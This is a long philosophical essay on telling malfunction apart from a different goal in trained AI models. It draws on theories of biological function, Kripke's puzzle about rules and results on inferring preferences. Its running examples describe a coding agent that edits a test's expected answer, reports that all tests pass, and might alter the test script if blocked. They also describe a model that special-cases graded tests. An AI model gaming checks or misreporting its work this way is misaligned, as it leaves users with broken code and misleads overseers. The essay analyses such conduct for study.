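# Telling malfunction apart from a different goal in trained AI systems

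## What malfunction means, and how training gives a model its behaviour

An artificial intelligence (AI) system malfunctions when it fails to perform its function. A system can also misbehave while working well, if it pursues an aim that its developers did not intend. Both explanations can fit the same action. Telling them apart matters to engineers, who have to repair the system. It also draws on an old philosophical dispute about what gives anything a function.

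A programmer asks a coding agent, a program built around a language model that can read and edit files and run commands, to repair some code that sorts dates, because an automatic test keeps failing. Instead of fixing the code, the agent changes the test's expected answer to match the wrong output, runs the tests again and reports that they all pass. On the malfunction reading, the agent failed at its function of repairing code, perhaps because it lost track of which file held the mistake or took the test to be out of date. On the different-goal reading, it competently pursued an aim other than the intended one, such as getting the tests to pass in the easiest way. The two readings call for different remedies. An agent that confused the files needs a better memory or clearer instructions, but the same improvements may only make an agent that aims to pass tests more skilful at rewriting them.

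Nobody wrote a line of code telling the agent to edit tests, so either reading needs some account of where the behaviour came from.

### How a model gets its behaviour

A language model is a very large calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The training program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual continuation more probable. After trillions of words, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, whether a sonnet or a Python program. At this point it has no consistent tendency to be helpful, because the text it learned from contains examples of both helping and hindering.

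Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and on scores. For some scores, human raters compare two answers and pick the better one, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the score. When a program can check the result, such as by running tests on code, it can provide the score instead. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at each task, and training adjusts its weights to make whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score depends on what the grader detects, which may not include everything the developers care about. If an agent passes by editing the tests and the grader misses it, training makes the agent more likely to edit tests again.

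Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Investigators read it for clues about why a model did something and often find them, but it may not include everything that influenced what the model did.

Developers choose the text, the examples and the scoring, and training strengthens whatever behaviour those choices favour, intended or not. In this respect, a trained model is more like an organ than a carburettor, in which an engineer designed every part for a purpose. Philosophers of biology have argued since the 1970s about how organs can have functions, and fail at them, when no engineer designed them.

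### Functions from history

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise that doctors find useful. Biologists count the pumping as the heart's function and the noise as a side effect. A theory of function has to explain the difference.

*Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2024) traces the most widely accepted answer to Larry Wright, who proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the consequence that explains why it is there. This sounds like backwards causation, since a heart has to exist before it can pump. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided this problem in the 1980s by appealing to natural selection. Past hearts pumped, and their pumping helps explain why present hearts exist. On this selected-effect theory, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured or retained it in the past. The philosopher Justin Garson, one of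 the theory's main defenders, uses the example of zebra stripes. Biting flies avoid striped surfaces, so striped zebras left more descendants than plain ones, and the function of the stripes is therefore to deter flies.

The theory's main attraction is that it explains malfunction. An infant may be born with a heart too malformed to pump blood. The infant's ancestors survived long enough to have offspring because their hearts pumped. The thumping sound their hearts made did not help them survive. Pumping therefore explains why the population has hearts now, which makes it the function of hearts. The infant's heart has this function because of its ancestry, but whether it can pump depends on its muscle and valves today. It malfunctions because it cannot perform the function it has. Garson compares having a function to being a sibling or an igneous rock. All three depend on where something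 came from rather than on what it can do now.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon object to the selected-effect theory by asking how William Harvey could have identified the heart's function two centuries before Darwin, when he knew nothing of selection. This seems the weakest of the many objections to the theory. Garson offers it as an account of what functions turn out to be, just as water turned out to be H2O, and people recognised water long before they knew that. New traits are a more serious problem. A mutation that lets a bacterium digest an unfamiliar sugar may save its life at once, yet under the theory the trait has no function until selection has acted on it.

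A deeper criticism targets the claim that functions explain why traits exist. In *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*, Christie, Brusse and colleagues argue that this holds only under restrictive assumptions, and that it fails when a trait's benefit changes as the trait spreads. For example, about 1 per cent of male ruffs, a wading bird, mimic females, and selection can keep a trait rare if it helps its bearers only while it is rare. Saying that the mimicry helps its bearers leaves out the rarity, which is most of the explanation. Christie and colleagues think this also weakens verdicts about malfunction, because the theory's claims about what is normal depend on its ability to explain traits. The problem looks small for hearts, because better pumping has kept benefiting animals however many of them have it.

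### Functions from present contribution

Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 to define function without reference to history. As Mark Couch describes the method in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, an investigator picks a capacity of a system, such as the body's ability to circulate blood, and breaks it down into simpler capacities of the parts and the way they fit together. A part's causal-role function is what it now contributes to the capacity of the system that contains it. On this view, Harvey's discovery presents no puzzle, and the bacterium's new trait has a function as soon as it appears.

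Cummins's theory cannot easily account for malfunction, because it defines a part's function as what the part contributes to the larger system. An infant's heart that moves no blood contributes nothing to circulation, so under this theory it has no pumping function and cannot fail at it. Cummins accepted this consequence, but others have tried to avoid it.

One way is to rely on the investigator's choice of capacity. A cardiologist who wants to explain circulation can point out that a particular heart doesn't contribute what circulation needs, and call that a malfunction. But Cummins also held that parts have functions only relative to such choices. Relative to the body's capacity to make sounds, the heart's function is to make noise, so a heart that pumped perfectly but silently would be faulty to anyone studying that capacity. In Garson's example, a rock without valuable minerals disappoints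 a prospector, but nothing has gone wrong with the rock. If malfunction is only the absence of what somebody was looking for, the concept cannot settle an argument between two people who want different things from the same system.

Another way is to compare the part with typical members of its kind. Ron Amundson and George Lauder point out that anatomists can recognise a malformed heart as a heart from its structure and its resemblance to the hearts of related species, without referring to what hearts were selected to do. This identifies the organ but doesn't set a standard for how well it should work. Christopher Boorse, a philosopher of medicine, sets a statistical one. He compares an organ with its counterparts in organisms of the same species, sex and age group, and counts performance below the level typical of that group as impairment.

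Griffiths and Matthewson, in *Evolution, dysfunction and disease*, show that judging malfunction by what is typical can class disease as normal. Body lice once infested nearly all of humanity, and if diabetes became typical of some population, its diabetics would count as normal. The verdict also depends on the comparison group. Almost everyone aged 80 has osteoarthritis, so a stiff and painful knee is normal among 80-year-olds but not among 20-year-olds, and statistics cannot settle which group to use. Boorse has at times accepted the result and held that medicine is wrong to call such ordinary decline disease. A rare trait may also be harmless, as when a young man whose heart ranks in the lowest 1 per cent for pumping efficiency still gets all the blood he needs. The selected-effect theory avoids these verdicts because it allows that every member of a species could be defective at once.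 Typicality is even less useful for judging a thing that exists in thousands of identical copies, since every copy is typical.

Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, welcome a newer reply by Brandon Conley, who denies that a defective part has lost its role. A failing heart can usually still pump well under some conditions, such as with drugs or after surgery. The circulation depends on that heart as it would on a healthy one, so if the heart needs medication, the circulation does too. The heart keeps its function, and it malfunctions because it needs help in circumstances where a healthy heart would not. This fits ordinary illness better than the other replies do, but it requires a standard for which circumstances count as normal, and Conley leaves that standard open. It might come from statistics, evolutionary history or a designer's intentions, all of which lie outside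 the causal-role analysis itself.

### Whether a defective heart belongs to the kind

Paul Sheldon Davies argues that the selected-effect theory cannot account for malfunction either. His objection concerns what exactly selection favours. When soot blackened the trees around Manchester in the nineteenth century, birds picked off the pale peppered moths and the dark ones multiplied. Selection favoured dark wings specifically, so we would call a pale wing a different variant rather than a failed dark wing.

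Davies applies the same reasoning to hearts. Selection favoured hearts that had the capacity to pump. If that capacity defines the kind, a heart born without it doesn't belong to the kind, so it has no function that it could fail to perform. If the definition is looser and includes any heart-like variant, the theory implies that variants selection never favoured also have the function. Davies concludes, as Couch reports in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that "natural traits cannot malfunction". On this view, people call a heart defective because they have seen similar hearts pump and expected this one to do the same.

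The objection applies to fewer cases than Davies supposed. A heart that pumped for fifty years and then failed had the favoured capacity when it formed. It therefore counted as a heart on any definition, and nothing in the theory implies that it stopped being one when it lost that capacity. That leaves hearts that were defective from birth. To count those as hearts, a defender of the historical approach can require both that the organ descend from organs that pumped and that selection favoured for pumping, and that its structure fall within the range that heart development produces when it comes reasonably close to a working heart.

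In Holt-Oram syndrome, mutations in a single gene, TBX5, cause heart defects, most often in the wall between the heart's left and right sides. The organ still has the structure of a heart and still pumps, though less well than it should, so it counts as a malfunctioning heart. A shapeless lump of tissue in the chest with the same ancestry would not count as a heart, because it lacks the structure. A perfect replica that formed by chance would have no function, because it isn't descended from earlier hearts.

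There is no formula for how close counts as reasonably close. For organs that may not matter much, since nature contains real borderline cases. But if we accept the reply, history alone is no longer enough to determine whether something is malfunctioning. Somebody also has to look at structure and development and decide which things count as attempts at the same thing.

### Selection without offspring, and functions from goals

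People and animals inherit their hearts but learn much of their behaviour. An infant finds that a piercing cry brings its father faster than a soft one, and the piercing cry becomes a habit. Similarly, some connections in a developing brain outlast others because of what they do, even though neurons don't reproduce. Garson thinks these processes create functions just as natural selection does. In his generalised selected-effect theory, a trait's function is whatever activity caused it to out-reproduce or outlast its rivals within a population. Differential retention is therefore enough, even without reproduction. The idea that learning resembles selection goes back at least to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who described in 1905 how reinforcement preserves some behaviours while others die out.

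The standard objection is that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because of their hardness, yet the hardness is not for anything, and a rock that wears away has not malfunctioned. Garson first answered that the members of a population must affect one another's chances of lasting, which rocks lying apart do not. Neander suggested a pile of rocks that grind each other down. Garson then required each member to interact with many others, and critics responded with rocks tumbling down a mountainside and rocks in a polishing drum. His present version requires members to affect one another through their use of a common resource, as animals do around a pool of water, and rocks use no such resource. This last revision is natural enough, because selection needs rivals and rivals must have something to compete for, though so many revisions in a row might look suspicious. Whether a model's competing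 responses during training meet that condition is a further question.

Generalising the theory also allows functions to conflict. Evolution gave the brain's reward system the function of pursuing things like food and sex, and learning can give the same system the function of pursuing cocaine to the exclusion of both. Harriet Fagerberg objects to Garson's theory because it allows such conflicts. Garson accepts that they exist but says the older theory allows them too, because selection works at several levels. For example, sexual aggression in water striders may benefit the individual while selection between groups works against it. If he is right, one behaviour can fulfil one function and violate another, so we can't say whether something malfunctioned without specifying which function we mean.

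García-Valdecasas and Deacon object to all selection theories because they see selection as a passive filter. They argue that organisms do the work of staying alive, so a theory of function should start from that work. Dong and Piccinini also base function on what traits do in the present. Their goal-contribution account defines a function as a regular contribution by a type of trait to an organism's goals, which they list as survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Because the contribution must be regular, headaches do not gain the function of saving people from bombs if one happens to send someone to a pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office.

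On this account, a malfunction is a failure to perform a function at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation. Dong and Piccinini therefore count the slowing of digestion during hard exercise as a trade-off rather than a malfunction. The gut appears to underperform when viewed alone, but the body has limited resources and is sending blood to the muscles, where it is needed most.

The account works well for organisms because their goals are easy to list. Organisms that didn't survive and reproduce would die out. It is less helpful for a system whose goals are in dispute. On this account, we need to know a system's goals to identify its functions, so we can't use its functions to work out its goals.

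### Trouble without malfunction

A trait can cause harm without being defective. Most mammals, including most people of East Asian descent, stop producing lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, when they are weaned. An adult who no longer makes the enzyme may fall ill after drinking milk, even though production stopped just as it did in their ancestors, who drank no milk as adults. This is a mismatch, in which a trait works as selection shaped it to, but causes harm because conditions differ from those in which it was selected. Griffiths and Matthewson compare a doctor's advice to avoid dairy with advice to pale-skinned visitors to Australia to wear sunscreen, which doesn't imply that their skin is faulty. They allow, however, that the stomach trouble itself might count as a disorder, whatever caused it.

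Their comparison also implies, less comfortably, that two people can drink the same milk and feel equally ill, one from a mismatch and the other from a malfunction, when only their ancestral histories differ. In northern European populations, which came to depend on milk, selection favoured people who kept making lactase as adults. If a person of that ancestry cannot digest milk, something has failed. Osteoarthritis is a malfunction in everybody, because selection never favoured stiff joints at any age.

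A mismatch can also arise within a single life. In *The Developmental Plasticity Challenge to Wakefield's View*, Garson considers a child who adapts to one environment and then grows up to live in a different one. Habits that helped in the first environment cause harm in the second. Garson argues that some mental disorders may begin this way, with no broken mechanism inside the person.

Fever is one of the body's ways of fighting infection, so suppressing it on sight can be a mistake, even though it looks like a failure of temperature control. Physicians have disagreed for centuries about whether madness can also serve a purpose. Garson (2024), in *Madness-as-strategy as an alternative to psychiatry’s dysfunction-centered model*, describes one long-standing approach that takes madness to mean that something in the person is not working as it should, and another that holds that everything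 is working as it should and the madness serves a purpose. Around 1800, the French physician Philippe Pinel took the second view of certain psychotic episodes. He likened them to fever and thought that they should usually run their course in a safe place.

Garson's contrast differs from the more familiar one between biology and psychology. A therapist who blames panic attacks on a faulty pattern of thought is describing a breakdown, and so is a colleague who blames brain chemistry. Editions of the official American manual of mental disorders have fallen on both sides of Garson's contrast. The first, in 1952, described whole classes of disorder as ways of coping with stress, and the third, in 1980, linked every disorder to a dysfunction.

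Whether doctors see a condition as a malfunction or as serving a purpose affects how they treat it. Garson (2025), in *Précis of Madness*, thinks depression is probably an evolved signal that something in a person's surroundings is going badly, so doctors should spend more time finding out what is wrong and less on suppressing the signal with drugs. By contrast, he treats the confusion of Lewy body dementia as a plain case of dysfunction because, as far as he knows, it comes from misfolded proteins building up in the brain. Each condition needs its own evidence before anyone can say which view fits. In *Justin Garson, Madness*, the BJPS Review of Books reviewer also came to think that one can see madness as purposeful and still treat it within medicine. Fever supports this, because a useful fever can rise until it does harm.

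### Functions and goals

All these theories can give a function to a part, but the different-goal reading needs more than a function, because it credits a whole agent with an aim. Here, an agent has a goal to the extent that it steers towards some outcome and changes its methods when circumstances change. A thirsty dog that finds its usual path to the river flooded will look for another path. A heart has the function of pumping, and reflexes speed it up or slow it down, but it doesn't look for another way to get oxygen to the tissues when an artery is blocked. That is why people don't explain heart failure by saying the heart had a different goal.

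Functions and goals can also differ within one agent. A burglar's eyes, hands and heart may all work perfectly while serving a goal that other people want to stop. Addiction is more complicated because it combines a malfunction in one part with a goal that the whole person pursues competently. Someone may plan with great skill to obtain cocaine, while the reward system behind the craving fails at what it evolved to do.

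On the different-goal interpretation, the coding agent's goal is to make the tests pass. If the programmer locked the test file, such an agent would tend to look for another way to produce a pass, perhaps by altering the script that runs the tests. An agent that had merely mixed up two files would have no reason to look for a workaround.

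## Which function a trained model has, and why behaviour alone cannot reveal its goal

Anyone who calls a trained model faulty has to measure it against some standard, such as its intended function, which is what the developers meant the system to do. Another standard is the reinforced function, or selected-effect function, of a learned behaviour, which is the effect that led training to reward and keep that behaviour. A third is the model's causal-role function, which is what it now contributes to a larger system, such as a company's process for producing software.

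### One shortcut, three verdicts

Suppose developers want a model that writes correct programs. One training task is to write a program that reports whether a given year is a leap year. The grader runs the program on 2000, 2023, 2024 and 2025, and scores it 1 if all four answers are right. A correct program must check whether the year is divisible by 4, 100 and 400. The model instead writes a shorter program that returns yes for 2000 and 2024 and no for every other year. Programmers call this special-casing the tests. The program scores 1, and training makes the model more likely to do this again.

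The model has failed at its intended function, because its program is wrong about 2028. It has still performed its reinforced function, since special-casing survived training by passing the tests and has just passed them again. The causal-role verdict depends on which larger system we consider. The shortcut helps raise the average score in the training run. If a hotel's booking software later relies on the program, the shortcut will not help it take bookings correctly and will make it lose a day in February 2028.

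The verdicts are reversed if the grader wrongly expects 1900 to be a leap year. A model that writes a correct program then does what its developers wanted but not what earns reward.

In ordinary speech, a malfunction is a failure to perform the intended function. By that standard we can tell that something has gone wrong, but not whether the cause is a malfunction or a different goal. An agent that confuses two files and an agent that aims to pass tests both leave the code broken. The function that training reinforced is a better clue to the cause. A model that special-cases a customer's examples, when no grader is there to reward it, may be doing just what training shaped it to do. The failure would then be a mismatch between its training and its current setting, like the stomach trouble of an adult who has stopped making lactase and drinks milk.

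A model can have several reinforced functions, because its training has several stages. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) points out that people take a model trained to predict text and use it for tasks such as translating sentences or writing Python. The paper compares the resulting problems to those of a body shaped for walking on four legs that now walks on two. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that a change of use can bring a new function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer began to sell and refine it as one. In the same way, training on human ratings may give a model the function of satisfying users or sounding agreeable. Both differ from being right, so the new function may still not be the intended one.

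### Whether training is selection

A behaviour can have a reinforced function only if training resembles selection closely enough. Natural selection works on populations, such as herds in which striped zebras outbred plain ones. Training usually alters a single network that doesn't compete with others. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error.

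Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, defend the comparison between training and natural selection. They consider theories on which an internal state represents something only if it has the right sort of function, which is usually thought to come from a history of selection. They argue that training tends to retain arrangements of weights that reduce error, much as evolution tends to retain traits that improve fitness, so an arrangement's function is its part in reducing error. They accept that mutations are random whereas gradient descent changes weights in a helpful direction, but think this makes no difference because both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

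They seem right about randomness. The selected-effect theory requires that a trait's past effects explain why it is still there, however it first arose. But their reply doesn't address the missing population.

Garson's generalised theory can help here, since it requires only that some things outlast their rivals in competition for a common resource. In reinforcement learning, the rivals are the different ways one model might respond to a task, and the resource is probability. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 100 per cent, so one can rise only if others fall.

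Suppose the model special-cases the tests in 10 per cent of its attempts and tries to write a general program in the other 90 per cent. Special-casing always scores 1, while the general programs are harder to get right and average 0.5. In a simplified form of training, each way of responding grows in proportion to its average score, so the odds of special-casing double every round. Its share rises from 10 per cent to 18, 31, 47 and then 64 per cent over four rounds. Special-casing has overtaken general programs because of what it did, although no network has reproduced.

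The first stage of training fits this account less well, because the model makes no attempts for a grader to compare. But a network can still contain competing mechanisms for the same job. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network to do modular addition, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network first memorised the answers, so it got every training example right but did badly on new ones. After 10,000 passes through the training data, it had learned a general method that also worked on new sums. The network contained both mechanisms before the memorised answers disappeared.

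Differential retention therefore covers much of what happens in training, but it doesn't give a function to every trait that training preserves. If the special-cased programs happened to use short variable names, training would make short names more common too, but the names would have no function, just as the heart's thumping has none.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply philosophical theories of meaning to an imaginary system called SmartCredit, which gives a loan applicant named Lucie a credit score of 550 out of 1,000. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases, adjusting it until its scores came close to those that human assessors had given. With other training data, the same starting network might have ended up judging people's politics or favourite films. Cappelen and Dever therefore look for the source of the output's meaning in facts outside the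 network, such as its causal history. To explain how the output can be about a particular person, they propose a hypothesis based on functions.

SmartCredit also shows how a training history can leave a system's function unclear. The bank presumably wants scores that predict who will repay, but training rewarded scores that matched the assessors'. If the assessors were prejudiced against people like Lucie, her score of 550 might be a mistake about her or an accurate copy of their judgement, depending on which function the system has.

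### What the frog is snapping at

Philosophers have argued about the same problem in frogs. A frog snaps at any small, dark thing that moves past, and in its pond those things are mostly flies. In *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, Müller (2007) sets out the view that something in the frog's brain represents a fly because its function is to help the frog survive by catching flies. He adds that it is hard to pin down one exact content this way, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake if the function is to detect flies, but if the function is to detect small, dark, moving things, its detector has worked perfectly and the frog has been unlucky. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Karen Neander chose the second description for toads.

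Both descriptions fit the frog's history, because nearly everything small, dark and moving in the ancestral pond was a fly. Theorists can favour "small dark things" by emphasising what the mechanism responds to, or "flies" by emphasising how snapping benefited the frog, since pellets provided no food.

A model trained on ratings raises a similar question. Suppose that raters judge 1,000 of its answers and rate 950 of them accurately. In those cases, training favours being correct and being rated correct equally. In the other 50, the raters make mistakes and the reward follows the rating. These 50 cases suggest that the effect training selected was being rated correct. In the frog's case, the rare exceptions favoured flies because a pellet cannot nourish a frog, whereas a mistaken rating rewards a model as much as an accurate one.

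The training record doesn't settle a behaviour's function or the model's goal. "Rated correct" might stand for something narrower, such as "long and confident", if those features swayed the raters. The function for which a behaviour was reinforced also may not be the model's goal. A model that aimed at correct answers and got most of them right might earn nearly as much reward as one that aimed at ratings. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) makes a related point by comparing the idea that every model's goal is to reduce its training error with the idea that every animal's goal is to spread its genes. It notes that animals don't particularly think about spreading their genes, but look for food and mates.

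### A bad adder or a good quadder

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in the 1980s that watching a system can never settle what it is computing. If he is right, an investigator who finds the history ambiguous can't resolve the question by watching the system instead.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains the puzzle with a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, she should have said 5. All her past answers fit both functions, and so would any instructions she once gave herself, because the sceptic can reinterpret those too.

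Mistakes cause a further problem. Someone might answer 6 + 5 with 10, 6 + 6 with 11 and 6 + 7 with 12. Most people would say she is adding badly. But if her answers determine which rule she follows, she must be following some other rule perfectly.

Kripke applied the argument to machines in lectures in 1984. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs one of them from a transcript. In the example, a calculator multiplies correctly up to some enormous number N and gives zero for anything larger. It may be multiplying imperfectly, or it may be perfectly computing a different function, "nultiplication", which gives exactly those results. Inspecting the mechanism doesn't settle which, because a sticking gear is a fault only if the machine's job is to multiply. Burgess thinks the crucial point is that malfunctioning isn't a physical property, since a machine malfunctions only relative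 to a program.

As Feser (2012) explains in *Kripke contra computationalism*, nobody can tell what counts as a calculator going wrong without first knowing which program it is running. The reply that the calculator would have given the right product if nothing had gone wrong therefore assumes what it is meant to prove.

For ordinary calculators, the designer's purpose determines what counts as a malfunction. Somebody built the machine to multiply, so zero is the wrong answer. Philosophers of computing have argued along the same lines, and *Miscomputing Individualistically* quotes Fresco and Primiero's view that a system miscomputes when it fails at the purpose for which its makers designed it. Feser objects that asking the programmer only confirms that nothing in the machine itself determines which program it runs. This objection matters a great deal to a philosopher who hopes to explain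 the mind as a program running on the brain, but much less to somebody who only wants to know whether a calculator is faulty.

### When nobody wrote the program

The designer reply only partly applies to a trained model. The developers wrote the training program, built the grader and knew what they wanted. Their intentions are enough to make the leap-year program wrong about 2028. But the designer of a calculator also decided how it would work, so a repairer can use her plans to find which part has departed from them. No one decided how a trained network would produce its answers, so there are no such plans to consult.

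Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, argues that all so-called miscomputation is either a hardware problem or a programming error. The special-casing model fits neither category well. The chips carried out every calculation correctly, and no programmer put an error into the weights by hand. The closest thing to a programming error is in the grader, which checked only four years. That error explains how the shortcut arose, but not whether the model now aims to pass tests or has only picked up a bad habit.

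*Computational Intention* gives the example of somebody who finds a program scribbled on a piece of paper, in a language she doesn't know, and runs it on several inputs. She hypothesises that it computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The person who wrote the program used that definition as a specification, so a wrong output would have meant that the program was faulty. The finder is using it as a theory, so a wrong output may mean that her theory is false. Developers are in both positions with a trained model, because they have a specification for what it should do but only a theory about what it is trying to do.

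Selection doesn't fully replace a programmer in determining which function a trained model has. Feser reports an argument by the philosopher Jeff Buechner that, for any program evolution might have put into human brains, some other program would have had equal survival value. The leap-year task has the same problem on a small scale, because the special-cased program and a correct one both score 1 on the four years tested.

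Some philosophers reject Kripke's argument altogether. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* defends the usual explanation of how a physical device can count as computing something against the charge that it is circular. Others say that the machine is adding because addition is the simplest function that fits. Kripke answered that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that a human measure might be open to the same doubts. Burgess describes another reply, drawn from David Lewis, but finds it hard to believe: the world has natural divisions of its own, like the planes along which a crystal splits, and these favour addition over its strange rivals.

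AI investigators can set aside the most radical form of the doubt. It applies equally to people and pocket calculators, and engineers can still repair calculators. They can also test another input. Trying 2028 rules out the possibility that the program computes leap years correctly, even if endless exotic alternatives remain. Kripke's narrower point still holds: the claim "it malfunctioned" is incomplete until somebody names the standard.

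### Three agents that act alike

A mathematical result establishes a similar difficulty for goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) is about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but its mathematics applies to any agent.

An agent can be modelled as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the agent values it. The planner, p, turns those values into choices, and contains all of the agent's rationality and bias. Together they produce the policy, p(R) = π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. An observer sees only the policy and must infer the planner and the reward function from it.

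If a coding agent can either repair the code or edit the test, and it always edits the test, it could be any of at least three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Value of editing the test | Value of repairing the code | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest value | Edits the test |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest value | Edits the test |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Edits the test whatever the values | Edits the test |

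The rational agent wants the test edited, which matches the different-goal reading. The anti-rational agent values repairing the code at 0 and editing the test at −1, but it reliably picks the option it values less. It is an extreme case of the malfunction reading, because it wants what its developers want and fails every time. The indifferent agent has no preference and acts from something like a reflex.

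Observing more behaviour doesn't tell the three agents apart. Suppose the programmer locks the test file and the agent alters the script that runs the tests instead. Altering the script has a value of 1 for the rational agent, −1 for the anti-rational one and 0 for the indifferent one, so all three again do the same thing. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never come up. Any reward function still fits that policy if it is paired with a suitable planner.

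Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits their data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. Reversing both the reward and the planner turns a rational agent into an anti-rational one that behaves the same way. These changes are small, so the two descriptions are almost equally long. This holds for every pair of planner and reward, so we can never use simplicity to distinguish a set of preferences from its exact opposite.

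They also show that all three agents in the table are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be. Running a planner on its reward produces the policy, so no pair can be much shorter to describe than the policy itself. Each of the three can also be built from the policy with a few extra instructions. The indifferent agent, for example, is the policy with an instruction to ignore all rewards. The proof requires a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language that gives a chosen explanation a very short description.

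The explanations that people find sensible are probably longer than the silly ones. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account of a person has to include many such details and say which are biases and which are preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that sensible explanations are longer, and they state this as a conjecture. If they are right, a preference for simplicity favours silly explanations over the sensible one.

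### What could break the tie

People often agree when they judge one another's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs, which observation alone cannot supply, about which preferences are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these beliefs normative assumptions.

Fairly weak assumptions remove the strangest candidates. If agents usually do better than chance at getting what they want, we can rule out the anti-rational agent. The indifferent agent also becomes unlikely if we assume that something that keeps reaching the same result by different routes probably prefers that result. Both assumptions seem reasonable for a model that plans competently on thousands of other tasks, since it would be odd for it to plan against its own goals on this one.

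Stronger assumptions can mislead. Researchers in this area often assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones and that their mistakes are random. This assumption fails when the mistakes are systematic, because a mistake that someone makes every time looks like a preference.

Looking inside the agent can also help, because opposite aims can lead to the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens, but Bob has been betting as though he has a very strong hand. Alice calls, matching his bet and ending the hand. She may want the money and be judging by the cards, which make it likely that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be judging by his confidence, which suggests that he will.

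Suppose we can read the procedure Alice uses to decide whether to call. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50 per cent. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50 per cent. The procedures suggest that the first Alice is playing to win money, while the second is playing to lose because she wants Bob. But we can infer these goals only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really stands for her chance of winning, and the quantities inside a neural network have no labels.

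Researchers can sometimes work out the labels themselves. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. The researchers then trained probes, small programs that read the model's internal activity, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers altered the activity that seemed to represent a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is good evidence that the activity represented the board and that the model was using that representation.

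Probing a model for its aims is harder than probing it for the positions of pieces on a board. Li's team knew where every piece was, so they could check their probes. Smith and colleagues argue that research on detecting deception lacks this advantage, because nobody has enough examples of models that are definitely being deceptive or definitely honest.

### What it is to have a goal

Philosophers also disagree about what it means for a system to have a goal. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent, attributing to it beliefs and desires that fit its behaviour, and assuming it will act on them. Smith and colleagues adopt a practical version for language models, on which a model has a belief or a goal to the extent that attributing one to it predicts what it does. Programmers already do this when they say, for example,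 that Gemini "thinks" they are using a different Python tool. If naming the right tool in the prompt fixes the problem, attributing that belief to Gemini has led to a successful prediction.

Realists about mental states think a system has a belief only if some internal structure expresses what it believes, so being able to predict its behaviour is not enough. The same would apply to goals. Smith and colleagues allow that such a structure may be enough for a belief, but deny that it is necessary.

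The choice affects how worrying the three agents are. Someone who takes the intentional stance assumes from the start that an agent is rational, so they never consider the anti-rational agent. They can also accept that some questions about what an agent believes or wants have no answer. In an example from Smith and colleagues, a man has left his keycard at home, and there may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed, in the bedroom or in his coat pocket. Similarly, if two descriptions of a model's goal predict the same behaviour in every situation that matters, there may be nothing further to discover. A realist can reply that the two versions of Alice make the same move but want different things, because different procedures are running inside them.

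The realist seems right about Alice. But even a defender of the stance could distinguish her two procedures by letting her see Bob's cards, so the two sides would often run the same experiments.

Language models are difficult subjects on either view. Smith and colleagues point out that if you know two of the three things, an agent's beliefs, its desires and its actions, you can often work out the third. An animal's desires are easy to guess, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain, and what it appears to believe may change with the wording of a prompt or because it has started to play a role. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models behave stably enough for goals to be the best explanation of their behaviour, and find the evidence from games suggestive but not decisive.

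### Five kinds of evidence

Investigators therefore combine several kinds of evidence with modest assumptions about how agents work. They can start by checking whether the model had the ability and the information to do what was intended. If it writes a correct leap-year program 98 times out of 100 when it cannot see any tests, its special-casing doesn't come from ignorance of the calendar. It may still have misunderstood the request, so investigators also need to check whether the instructions made clear that the program should work for every year. Having both the ability and the information makes a malfunction less likely but doesn't rule it out, since people also make mistakes at things they know how to do.

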